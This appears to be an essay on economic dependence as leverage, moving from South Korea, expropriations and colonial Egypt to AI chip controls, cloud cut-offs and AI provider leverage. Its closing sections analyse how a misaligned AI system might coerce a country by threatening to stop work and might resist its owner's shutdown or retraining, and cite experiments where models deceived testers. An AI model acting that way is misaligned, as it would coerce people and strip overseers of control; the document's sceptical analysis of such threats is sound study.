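Many economists attribute South Korea's rise to openness instead. Anne Krueger, later chief economist of the World Bank, argued that the economy took off when the government devalued the currency in the 1960s and stopped penalising exporters. The timing supports her argument, since growth was already close to 10% a year in the decade before the heavy-industry drive. Exporters could also buy foreign materials duty-free, so some scholars think they worked under something like free trade.

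Lane's results don't test Krueger's account of that first decade, because they begin with the heavy-industry drive. Her account explains what followed less well. Foreign lenders who judged Korea by its existing strengths refused to finance steel and ships, which became two of its largest exports. Openness and state direction probably both mattered, and both camps thought exporting was important. Krueger thought it exposed firms to competition, and Amsden thought it showed officials which firms to support.

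A stronger objection is that few other countries could have done this. American aid paid for roughly 70% of South Korea's imports between 1953 and 1962 and about a third of Taiwan's investment between 1951 and 1965. In 1986 the United States still bought about 40% of South Korea's exports and nearly half of Taiwan's. It tolerated their trade barriers for decades because it wanted strong anti-communist allies. Frank argued in 1982 that other countries could not copy the Asian exporters.

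American aid and market access were not enough on their own to make a country rich. In 1960 the Philippines had American bases, preferential access to the American market and a higher income per head than South Korea. But its landowning class survived, and by 2000 South Korea's income per head was about six times higher. South Korea grew slowly in the 1950s, when aid was most generous, and quickly in the 1960s as aid declined. Taiwan grew faster after American economic aid ended in 1965 and kept growing after the United States broke off diplomatic relations in 1979.

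The military threat probably mattered more than the money. It gave both governments a reason to care about industrial results and Washington a reason to tolerate methods it opposed elsewhere. Few dependent countries have had a patron that needed them to become strong.

### What escape required and how long it took

Frank's theory fails for South Korea and Taiwan, which industrialised while their ties to the centre were very close. Cardoso and Faletto's version explains the 1960s fairly well, when South Korean factories assembled foreign designs from imported parts, but it explains the 1990s poorly, because by then companies such as Samsung and Taiwan's chip maker TSMC were developing their own technology. Prebisch's policy advice holds up best, whatever the price data show. South Korea industrialised through trade, as he had advised, while many governments that cited him protected factories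 that exported little.

Both states had to be stronger than their own landowners and business owners, and able to withdraw help from firms that failed. Lane thinks success probably depends on capable officials and on politics that let them work. Both countries were dictatorships until the late 1980s, with tight controls on trade unions, so the workers who bore much of the burden could not vote against it. South Korea's escape took about 35 years, if measured from Park's coup to 1996, when the country joined the OECD, a group of rich market economies.

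The United States kept some control throughout, with roughly 60,000 soldiers in South Korea in the 1960s and about 40,000 after 1971. In 1963, when Park tried to prolong military rule, the United States held back aid and he agreed to an election, which he narrowly won. In January 1976 his government gave up a French plant for extracting plutonium after American officials threatened its reactor loans and the alliance. Both decisions meet the working test applied to Argentina, because Park plainly wanted the opposite and could not accept the consequences of refusing. The United States did not use its leverage to stop South Korea's industrial policy, although American lenders and advisers disliked much of it.

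Industrial success reduced South Korea's dependence on the United States much more in trade than in defence. In July 2025, South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States to get a 15% tariff instead of 25%, while about 28,500 American soldiers were still stationed on South Korean soil.

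## How informal control breaks down: seized assets and reluctant occupation

South Korea took decades to outgrow much of its dependence, but informal control can also break down suddenly. A host government may seize foreign-owned mines, oil wells or railways, which is called expropriation. Or the local government through which an outside power works may collapse, forcing that power to leave or take over the country.

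### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the American economist Raymond Vernon explained why foreign companies tend to lose their hold over host governments. A government that wants a mine has to offer good terms, because the company could dig somewhere else. Once the company has sunk the shafts and laid the railway, it can't take them away, so the government can demand better terms for itself. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, call this theory, the "obsolescing bargain", the best-known model of relations between foreign companies and host governments.

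Suppose a company is considering a $100 million mine that would earn $25 million a year after running costs. It could earn 10% on its money elsewhere, so it will build only if the government takes no more than $15 million a year. Once the mine is built, the equipment would sell for perhaps $20 million, which would earn $2 million a year elsewhere. The company would now stay even if the government took $23 million a year. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A company that expects it has a reason to meddle in the host country's politics before the government raises its take.

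A company is safer if it controls something the government needs, such as new technology, tankers or customers, because the government would still lose a lot by breaking with the company, even if it seized the mine.

### How often governments seized foreign property

The American scholar Stephen Kobrin counted expropriations in developing countries. He treated all of a country's seizures in one industry in one year as a single act, so some acts covered many firms. There were about 14 acts a year in the 1960s, more than 50 a year from 1970 to 1976 (with a peak of 83 in 1975), and about 16 a year in the rest of the 1970s. The total through 1985 was 598 acts in 79 countries. Of the more than 300 governments that held office in those countries, 28 carried out 374 of the acts.

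The economist Christopher Hajzler later studied seizures from 1993 to 2006 and found that they had been rising again since the mid-1990s but remained much rarer than in the 1970s. Mining and oil companies were the most exposed, and seizures tended to coincide with swings in mineral prices.

David Jodice, who studied 50 developing countries between 1968 and 1976, found that unstable export earnings were the best predictor of expropriation. He also found a link with political violence, but Minor, in *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, could not reproduce it. With the published data, violence explained at most 6.5% of the variation between countries, and in 35 of the 50 violence had fallen since the previous decade. Minor thinks economic trouble causes both the violence and the seizures. Yet a study of 1971 to 2006 found that governments in a financial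 crisis seized less. That finding and Jodice's on export earnings could both be right. Export earnings are unstable when prices soar as well as when they crash, and high prices make an oilfield more tempting to seize, while a government in a financial crisis needs foreign lenders.

Expropriations fell after 1976, probably for several reasons. Governments had already taken many of the biggest targets, and officials had learned to tax and regulate foreign companies they might once have seized. Later, investment treaties let companies sue host governments before international tribunals. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* argues that these agreements now protect investors from renegotiation, so governments have to get the original contract right. A government can still take an asset if it pays. Argentina seized 51% of the oil company YPF from its Spanish owner, Repsol, in 2012, and agreed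 two years later to compensate Repsol with about $5 billion in bonds.

### Iranian oil

In 1950 the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, majority-owned by the British government, paid about £50 million in tax to Britain and £16 million in royalties to Iran. Iran's parliament nationalised the industry in March 1951, and Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had led the campaign, became prime minister weeks later.

Anglo-Iranian could not move its refinery at Abadan, then the largest in the world, but it could still hinder sales of the oil. It threatened to sue anyone who bought it, and the other large companies stayed away and pumped more in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq instead. Iranian output fell by about 95% between 1950 and 1952. The British government considered sending troops to Abadan, but dropped the idea in September 1951 because President Truman would not support it.

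The boycott badly damaged Iran's finances but did not change its policy. Mosaddegh refused several compromises and governed for more than two years with almost no oil income. In August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped Iranian officers overthrow him, and about 300 people died in the fighting in Tehran. American officials cared less about the company's losses than about the risk that the crisis would bring communists to power.

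Even after the coup, Anglo-Iranian did not get its concession back. Under the 1954 settlement, Iran kept legal ownership of the oil and received half of the profits. A group of foreign companies ran the industry, with Anglo-Iranian holding 40%, American companies another 40%, and Shell and a French company the rest. The United States gained a client government, which lasted until the 1979 revolution.

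### Why the seizures of the 1970s held

Algeria took 51% of French oil companies' holdings in 1971. Iraq nationalised its main foreign oil company in 1972, Kuwait completed its takeover in 1975, and Venezuela took over its industry in 1976. Saudi Arabia bought out Aramco's American owners in stages by 1980. The companies protested and bargained over compensation, but no Western government reversed any of these takeovers by force.

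When Mosaddegh nationalised Iran's oil in 1951, the companies could replace it from neighbouring fields. By the early 1970s American production had peaked, there was little spare capacity, and so many governments were taking control of their oil at once that buyers could not boycott them all. Many companies stayed on as contractors and buyers of the crude, so they preferred a reduced role to a dispute. Britain withdrew its forces from the Gulf in 1971, and after Vietnam the United States was reluctant to fight another war.

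### Egypt, 1876 to 1882

Ismail Pasha, khedive (viceroy) of Egypt under the Ottoman sultan, borrowed heavily in Europe for railways, irrigation and the Suez Canal. In 1875 he sold his 44% share in the canal company to the British government for £4 million. By the spring of 1876 he owed about £90 million, roughly nine or ten times his yearly revenue, and stopped paying.

In May 1876 an international commission began to supervise Egypt's debt payments. That November Ismail accepted two controllers, a Briton for revenue and a Frenchman for spending. In 1878 he let a Briton become finance minister and a Frenchman public works minister. To save money, the new cabinet put about 2,500 army officers on half pay, and a crowd of them attacked the prime minister and the British finance minister in the street. Ismail dismissed the Europeans in April 1879. In June Britain and France got the sultan to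 depose him in favour of his son Tewfik.

A law of 1880 reserved roughly half of Egypt's revenue for creditors. The khedive, Tewfik, depended on the foreigners and had little to offer his own officers, landowners and assembly, the weakness Robinson saw in such rulers. In September 1881 Colonel Ahmed Urabi, one of the few Egyptian-born officers of his rank in an army run by a Turkish-speaking elite, led troops to the Abdin Palace in Cairo and forced Tewfik to change his government. A few months later the assembly claimed the right to vote on the half of the budget that did not go to creditors. The controllers objected, and Britain and France sent a joint note backing Tewfik, which pushed more Egyptians towards Urabi.

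Britain and France sent warships to Alexandria in May 1882. Riots there in June killed about 50 Europeans and a larger number of Egyptians. On 11 July, after the French ships had left, the British fleet bombarded the city's forts. That month William Gladstone's government asked the Commons for £2.3 million to strengthen British forces in the Mediterranean, according to *Supply* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

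On 10 August Sir Henry Drummond Wolff, an opposition member, asked whether Britain meant to keep Egypt indefinitely once it had beaten Urabi. According to *Mr Gladstone and Egypt*, a newspaper account of the debate, Gladstone replied that "of all things in the world" this was one he did not contemplate, and that it would break his government's pledges to Europe. British troops defeated Urabi's army at Tel el-Kebir on 13 September and entered Cairo the next day.

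Historians still argue about why Britain occupied Egypt. Gallagher and Robinson describe a cabinet whose members agreed on intervention for different reasons, including the Suez Canal, the bondholders and fear that France would step in. About four fifths of the ships using the canal were British. Egyptian bonds made up over a third of Gladstone's investments, according to H. C. G. Matthew, who edited his diaries. That does not prove he went to war to protect them, and he had resisted intervention for months.

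Britain planned to restore Tewfik's government and leave. Gallagher and Robinson argue that the invasion had wrecked that government, so it could not stand without British troops. In November 1882 Gladstone told the Commons that Britain would keep a force in Egypt, at Egypt's expense, until the Egyptians had reorganised their army and administration. The Spectator's *Mr. Gladstone's Statement on Egypt* put the garrison at 12,000 men, or about 1.7 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, and pointed out that a power whose army was funded by the Egyptian treasury would have to direct that treasury. Gladstone summed up the result more gloomily, saying, "We have done our Egyptian business, and we are an Egyptian government."

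Britain then took on Egypt's commitments. Religious rebels in the Sudan, which Egypt ruled, destroyed an Egyptian army under a British commander in 1883 and killed General Charles Gordon at Khartoum in January 1885. The Spectator's *The Vote of Censure*, written soon afterwards, noted that Gladstone still wanted only to make Egypt fit to govern itself, even as his government took on new liabilities in the Sudan. In 1887 Drummond Wolff negotiated a treaty under which British troops would have left within three years, but France and Russia persuaded the sultan not to ratify it. The last British soldiers left in June 1956, 74 years after the invasion.

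### Haiti and the Dominican Republic

The American customs receivership in the Dominican Republic began in 1905, eleven years before the occupation. Woodrow Wilson's government later demanded wider control of Dominican finances and a new police force under American officers. In May 1916 the war minister, Desiderio Arias, rebelled against the president, and US Marines landed. The Dominican congress chose a new president, Francisco Henríquez y Carvajal, who refused the American terms. American officials then withheld the customs revenue, so the government could not pay its employees.

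Henríquez still refused. Control of the customs had given Washington a hold over the state's income, but that was not enough to make him sign. In November the United States proclaimed a military government, which ruled for eight years. The fighting, mostly against guerrillas in the east, killed or wounded about a thousand Dominicans, and American losses were far smaller. The Marines left in 1924. Rafael Trujillo, an officer in the force they had trained, took power in 1930 and ruled as a dictator until his assassination in 1961.

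In Haiti, by contrast, occupation came before customs control. The United States asked for control of the customs in 1914 and did not get it. That December, Marines took $500,000 in gold from Haiti's national bank to New York at the bank's request. On 28 July 1915, hours after a crowd killed President Vilbrun Guillaume Sam, American troops landed in Port-au-Prince. They took over the customs houses within weeks, and the United States obtained a treaty that formalized this control.

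The US occupation of Haiti lasted 19 years. The Marines revived an old law to force peasants to build roads, which helped start a revolt in 1918. The Marine Corps put the Haitian dead at more than 3,000, and some historians' estimates are several times higher. Probably fewer than 20 Marines died in combat. In December 1929 Marines fired on protesters at Les Cayes and killed at least a dozen, which strengthened the case in Washington for leaving. The last troops went home in August 1934.

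### Maurer's empire trap

In both countries American officials had begun with limited aims. In *The Empire Trap* (2013), Noel Maurer offers one explanation of how such commitments grew. When the US government protects a company abroad, other investors conclude that it will protect them too, and put more money into unstable countries. The next president faces more Americans with property at risk, some of them well connected, and a public that resents foreigners taking it. He finds it harder than his predecessor did to refuse to intervene, even if he sees no strategic gain in doing so.

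A company that expects to lose 10% of its capital to seizures in an average year needs an extra ten percentage points of profit to justify the risk. If it expects Washington to recover four fifths of its losses, it needs only two. Taxpayers pay the difference. Gulati's *Empire Lite* compares these interventions to bailouts for that reason, and notes that taxpayers resented them.

Investors often did well, but virtually all the Latin American receiverships failed, as *The Empire Trap* (2013), a review on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out. Gulati wonders whether partial control of another country's sovereignty can work at all, and suggests that Britain did better with full ownership. But British investors prospered in Argentina before 1914 with neither partial control nor full ownership.

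Maurer's trap fits some interventions better than others. Fear of Germany in the Caribbean, and of communism in Guatemala, probably mattered more than investors' property. Presidents could also refuse to intervene. When Mexico seized foreign oil companies in 1938, Franklin Roosevelt wanted good relations with Latin America as war approached in Europe, and sent no troops. The American companies got about $24 million plus interest in 1942, much less than they had claimed.

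### Whether force was avoided, postponed or hidden

Some outside powers avoided force altogether. The United States never occupied Peru, Bolivia or Ecuador, where Americans also ran revenue services, and most of the defaults that Mitchener and Weidenmier counted brought neither warships nor foreign tax collectors. But avoiding force usually meant accepting the loss when control failed. Ecuador and Peru ended American control by changing their own laws or governments, and oil companies lost their fields in the 1970s. Accepting such a loss did little harm to an outside power that could do without what it had lost.

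Where informal control could not prevent the use of force, it postponed it. Britain and France controlled Egypt's finances for six years before the invasion, and the United States controlled the Dominican Republic's for eleven. The delay did not obviously save anything. In Egypt, the foreign controllers weakened the government, which Britain later found it could not leave to rule alone, so financial control contributed to the more expensive occupation. Without foreign controllers, both countries might have collapsed into civil war, as the Dominican Republic already had more than once.

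Force was also present in many of the years that look peaceful. American gunboats patrolled the Dominican coast from the start of the receivership. After Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, a khedive still reigned in Cairo and Egyptian ministers still signed the decrees. The Spectator had predicted that Britain's envoy "need only recommend in private". In January 1884 the British government told its representative that ministers who would not follow its advice on important questions must leave office, and the prime minister, Sherif Pasha, resigned rather than give up the Sudan. The garrison shrank to a few thousand men, and Britain seldom had to use it. Egypt became formally independent in 1922, but the troops stayed. In February 1942, when King Farouk would not appoint the prime minister Britain wanted, British tanks surrounded the Abdin Palace, and he gave way that evening.

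## AI chips, cloud services and models as leverage for states and companies

A supplier of AI would have to rely on what its customers lose if it stops supplying them, whereas Britain relied on a garrison to control Egypt. That loss depends on which part of the service the supplier controls. Suppose a hospital in Portugal uses an application from a local company. The application sends its requests to an American model, which runs on chips in a data centre in Ireland. An American company designed the chips, and a Taiwanese company made them with Dutch machines. Someone could interrupt the service at any of these layers.

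| Layer | Main suppliers | Effect of a cut-off | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, several American firms | Factories run until machines need parts, but can't expand | Probably ten years or more |
| Chips | Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them | Installed chips keep working, but owners can't add more | Several years |
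| Data centres | Mostly American cloud companies | Rented computing stops at once | Days or weeks if another provider has room, 22 to 42 months to build one |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; Chinese companies for many open-weight models | The service stops at once | Hours to weeks |
| Applications | Many firms | Staff lose the tool, and perhaps the records in it | Days for a coding tool, years for a ministry's main systems |

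The building times come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) and run from project approval to working chips. The United Arab Emirates is the fastest and Germany the slowest. The other times are rough estimates.

In Keohane and Nye's terms, users of a foreign model are sensitive but not very vulnerable, because the service can stop within a minute but they can often replace it within a week. A chip maker that loses its supply of lithography machines may not feel the effects for months, but only ASML makes the most advanced ones. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell those machines to China, and Chinese chip makers still trail TSMC.

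The supply of computing is very concentrated. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%. Google holds about a quarter of the world total. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI cluster in operation. These counts miss computing that companies and governments keep secret, and the country figures show where the chips are rather than who controls them. An American company's data centre in Frankfurt counts as European, but the company still has to obey American law.

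By the loss formula, a country that bought 75% of its AI services from the United States would lose 29% of the usefulness of its AI services in a cut-off if σ were 5, and 94% if σ were 1.5. The 29% figure may be too low, since other suppliers may lack the capacity for extra customers. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that only a few companies can make AI chips and that the memory the chips need is also scarce.

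### American controls on chips

In October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. It wanted to limit the compute that Chinese companies could use for frontier models, which have both military and civilian uses. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for exports to almost every country, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

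After his October 2025 summit with President Xi, Trump loosened the controls on China, agreeing to let Nvidia sell it the H200 chip, which was a generation behind Nvidia's best, if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse such licences with case-by-case review. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, limited shipments to China to half the volume that American customers received. Even so, Nvidia said in August 2026 that its sales to Chinese data centres were near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This may be partly because Chinese regulators had been discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips since 2025.

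Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in Southeast Asia, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). A new American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this by requiring exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US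 AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives 750.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but largely exempts American-owned companies there, which only have to report. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers the United Arab Emirates and will immediately disrupt some Israeli chip designers.

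The control still applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre abroad starts renting chips it already owns to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs American permission, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre needs new chips every few years, so it has reason to obey even if American officials could never enter the building. The United States has similar leverage over foreign banks because they need dollar accounts in New York.

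The controls have denied China compute, but there is little sign that they have made its government do anything it would otherwise refuse. They have also let some chips through. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress in December 2026, a congressman who was there said Huang had accepted that some chips had ended up in China. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion column in The Business Times, says the strongest argument against tighter controls is that they give Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, a protected home market. South Korea's government deliberately gave its own industries the same protection.

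Congress may still go further. One bill would let it block export licences for China, and another would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling and servicing chip-making machines there. Ending servicing would give the United States leverage over factories China has already equipped.

The United States has had more success with third countries. In December 2023 the head of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the ruling family, said it would remove Chinese equipment because it could not work with both sides. G42 sold its shares in Chinese companies, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. G42 would probably have kept its Chinese partners if it could also have had American chips, so this case comes close to passing the working test. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity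 use. American forces have an air base in the Emirates, but the United States did not threaten force against either country.

### Companies that cut off customers

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped serving the court itself, but acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected. The court did not withdraw the warrant, and later that year it decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

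Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by the Russian company Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner in July 2025. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider and sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days. The sanctions did not apply in India, but Nayara still lost its email because Microsoft was cautious about European law.

Companies have also restricted access to AI models. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, and Chinese cloud companies immediately offered free credits to developers who switched to their models. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. These limits are mostly the companies' choice. Washington never enforced its export control on the parameters of advanced models, and the American rule of November 2026 abolished that control.

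The clearest test of a provider's leverage so far was a dispute between two American companies, OpenAI and SpaceX. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, a popular programming tool that lets developers choose among models from several suppliers. According to Fortune (2026), the deal would give SpaceX a coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and provide no new ones before then (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*). Its contract let it cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated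 OpenAI's terms.

The threat was weaker than it looked. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), and could also choose other companies' models. On 12 November OpenAI extended the access without setting a new end date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement under which the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and get its most advanced ones, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that SpaceX accepted stronger protections on how it may use the models and their outputs.

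OpenAI may therefore have got part of what it wanted, but neither company has published the terms, and OpenAI has not explained its change of mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wants more revenue before it sells shares to the public and can hardly afford to abandon a popular tool, while SpaceX wants to keep OpenAI's models in a product it has just paid $60 billion for and might like to rent data centres to OpenAI. If so, each side had enough to lose to prevent a break. A ministry in a small country would have much less to offer a supplier.

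### The case for lasting dominance

Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* warns that countries which import AI may become "sovereign in name but dependent in practice". It contrasts AI, which a handful of companies or even one person can withdraw, with oil, which many producers sell over many routes. It cites Musk's control over Ukraine's access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, as an example. Governments can also put pressure on AI companies based in their countries.

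This kind of dependence could grow even if no supplier planned it. Canada has committed $2 billion to national AI infrastructure, but American cloud companies run key facilities. An office that organises its records around one supplier's system, and stops training people to do the work without it, finds that supplier harder to leave every year. But Just Security gives no example of a government changing policy because someone threatened to withhold AI, so its warning is a forecast, and whether it comes true depends on how hard AI becomes to replace.

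Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that calls its own conclusions tentative, describes a more extreme outcome. Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, so a country twice as large as another stays twice as large if both grow at the same rate. If AI could do nearly all work, including the work of building more machines, a larger economy could add workers faster and its growth rate would rise with its size. The essay writes this as

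Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. If two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40 and k is 0.0005, the larger one initially grows 3% a year and the smaller one 2%. After 20 years they have reached 150 and 67, and after 30 years 600 and 100. After 33 years they have reached 6,000 and 118, and the larger economy produces 98% of the total. The equation gives infinite output soon afterwards, so it can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth.

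The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries would be the larger economy if they traded among themselves. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. Forethought thinks this plausible because, by its account, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. That figure only makes sense if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73% of the total, since eight times a quarter is more than the whole world. Angus Maddison's estimates suggest a smaller rise in Britain's share, from about 3% in 1700 to 9% in 1870. The same calculation would then give the United States a little over half of world output, barely past the threshold.

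No country can make everything it needs, and if the United States cut itself off it would have to reinvent ASML's chipmaking machines. Forethought argues that a country that already produced more than half of world output would stay ahead even if every country's output fell to a third, and that growth would be so fast that the losses would not last long. Such a country could use this position to get trade terms that preserved its lead. Britain and Argentina needed each other, but this country could do without any trading partner.

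Forethought itself finds another objection more convincing, that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Foreign companies could buy access to American models and train their own on the answers, or take American robots apart to copy them. AI would also be most useful combined with factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI might tell workers in Germany how to build robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought expects such an effort only from a small group that had seized power, or from an alliance trying to leave authoritarian states behind.

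A comment on the LessWrong copy of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that copying the leader's technology would become harder once AI systems do the research inside a data centre, because there would be no human experts to bribe or hire away. The commenter thinks that even a small nation with a long head start could then outgrow the world, unless other countries attacked or embargoed it. Replacing human researchers would protect research secrets, but it would do little to stop rivals from copying products that the leader sells abroad.

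Forethought also thinks it possible, but unlikely, that a single company could do this. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital. Others own about $400 trillion of that capital. If the company bought $1 trillion of machines and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. It would have only $1.7 trillion by then at the doubling time of about a year that Forethought first estimated, though faster doubling is more plausible according to a later note. The company's own government would have strong reasons to intervene, as Parliament did with the East India Company.

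The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from Kenneth Pomeranz's history of how Europe pulled ahead of China, and quotes Trump's promise that America will win the AI race. But selling AI to as many countries as possible would spread the technology, whereas Forethought's scenario requires the United States to withhold it.

### What limits the leverage

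Open-weight models most directly weaken a provider's threat to cut off access. A government can download one and keep it, much as countries store oil against an embargo, and no supplier can take it back. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. If a foreign provider cut off a tax office that had stored one, the office would fall back to roughly what it could have bought four months earlier. This protection would fade if developers stopped publishing new models, and a country still needs enough compute to run the models it has stored.

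Competition among providers also helps protect customers, as the Cursor dispute showed, but only against a company acting alone. The American government could order all American providers to leave a country, which is the joint threat that Clayton and colleagues describe. The main alternatives would then be Chinese services and open-weight models.

National compute programmes are meant to provide the remaining protection, but most are small or late. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its planned AI "gigafactories", but construction had not begun a year after the programme was announced. By December 2025 an OpenAI data centre in Texas was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. All of Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Building a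 data centre in Germany takes about three and a half years, much longer than the country needed to replace Russian gas.

However, Europe could resist a threat without matching American compute, because running an existing model for hospitals, courts and the army takes far less compute than training a leading one. Clayton and colleagues' point about small alternatives probably applies to routine office work, where an older model will do. It applies less to weapons or cyber defence, where an enemy with a better model could exploit even a gap of a few months. France's defence ministry has hired the French company Mistral to build its AI and keeps the data on French servers.

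Governments that buy AI can also make demands on its suppliers. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there in March 2023, and OpenAI restored it four weeks later after changing its privacy notices and adding an age check. China keeps American models out altogether. A host government can tax or seize a data centre, as some governments seized oilfields in the 1970s. But chips and servers make up most of a data centre's cost, and owners replace them every three to six years. A government that seized one would soon have outdated equipment and might never get another American chip. Vernon's "obsolescing bargain", in which a host government gains power over a foreign investor once the investment is built, therefore favours the host less here than it did with mines.

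Data centres abroad also need physical protection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Iran's military has publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the Gulf, including OpenAI's project in the Emirates. They cite an estimate that $100 million of war insurance there cost $5 million after the fighting began, 19 times the earlier price.

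## Whether an AI system could dominate through economic dependence

OpenAI's threat to cut off Cursor was a company's decision, in which its models played no part. But developers cannot yet reliably give an AI system exactly the goals they intend, and researchers call a system that pursues other goals misaligned. If a country came to rely on the work of misaligned systems, those systems might get their way by threatening to stop, as Russia did with gas. The AI actor here could be one system or many. It could control a country through dependence only if five things were true:

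1. AI does work that people cannot readily replace.
2. The AI system, and not its owner, decides whether the work continues.
3. Stopping would hurt people more than it would hurt the AI.
4. Governments cannot escape by switching to another system, seizing data centres or acting together.
5. The threat obtains broad obedience and not only narrow concessions.

If each of the five had a 60% chance of being true and they were independent, all five would hold about 8% of the time. But a more capable AI makes most of them more likely, so they are not independent and the combined chance would be higher. The 60% is only an illustration, and nobody has good numbers for any of them.

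### Whether people could take the work back

Many German leaders thought the country could not do without Russian gas, but it replaced most of that gas within a year. Governments may overestimate their dependence on AI in the same way. But Germany bought gas from other sellers, whereas a country that no longer trusted any AI supplier would need people who could still do the work. China gradually gained people who could run its customs service while foreigners were running it.

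In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms and workers to stop investing in a skill once they think machines will take it over, even before the machines have done so. If they are right, it will become harder every year to stop relying on AI, without anyone planning it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured a different kind of reliance. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of badly distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of chats that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more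 common between late 2024 and late 2025, perhaps because different people were leaving ratings. Users also rated these moderate and severe cases better than the average chat.

The study covers individuals, many of them asking about relationships or health, so it provides little evidence about ministries. Its definition of disempowerment also excludes the loss of a skill in itself, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. For leverage, though, the lost skill matters a great deal if somebody else can switch off the GPS. Whole offices may well lose the ability to work without AI, but this study does not test that claim.

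### Who decides whether the work continues

AI systems are currently the property of the companies that make them, as Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, so the owner decides what happens to them. A company has every reason to switch off or retrain a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40% if it could have one whose goals overlap by 80%. A misaligned system able to plan ahead would therefore have a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models deceived people or concealed their goals during tests. Those experiments are evidence that a system might try to resist its owner, but they fall well short of showing that it could keep running against the owner's will.

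Control can shift while the law stays the same, as it did in China's customs service after 1911. But Beijing could still dismiss the service's head once no foreign power would fight for him. An AI system would have no foreign navy to reinstate it, so to survive a dismissal it would need computers its owner could not reach, or people willing to defend it.

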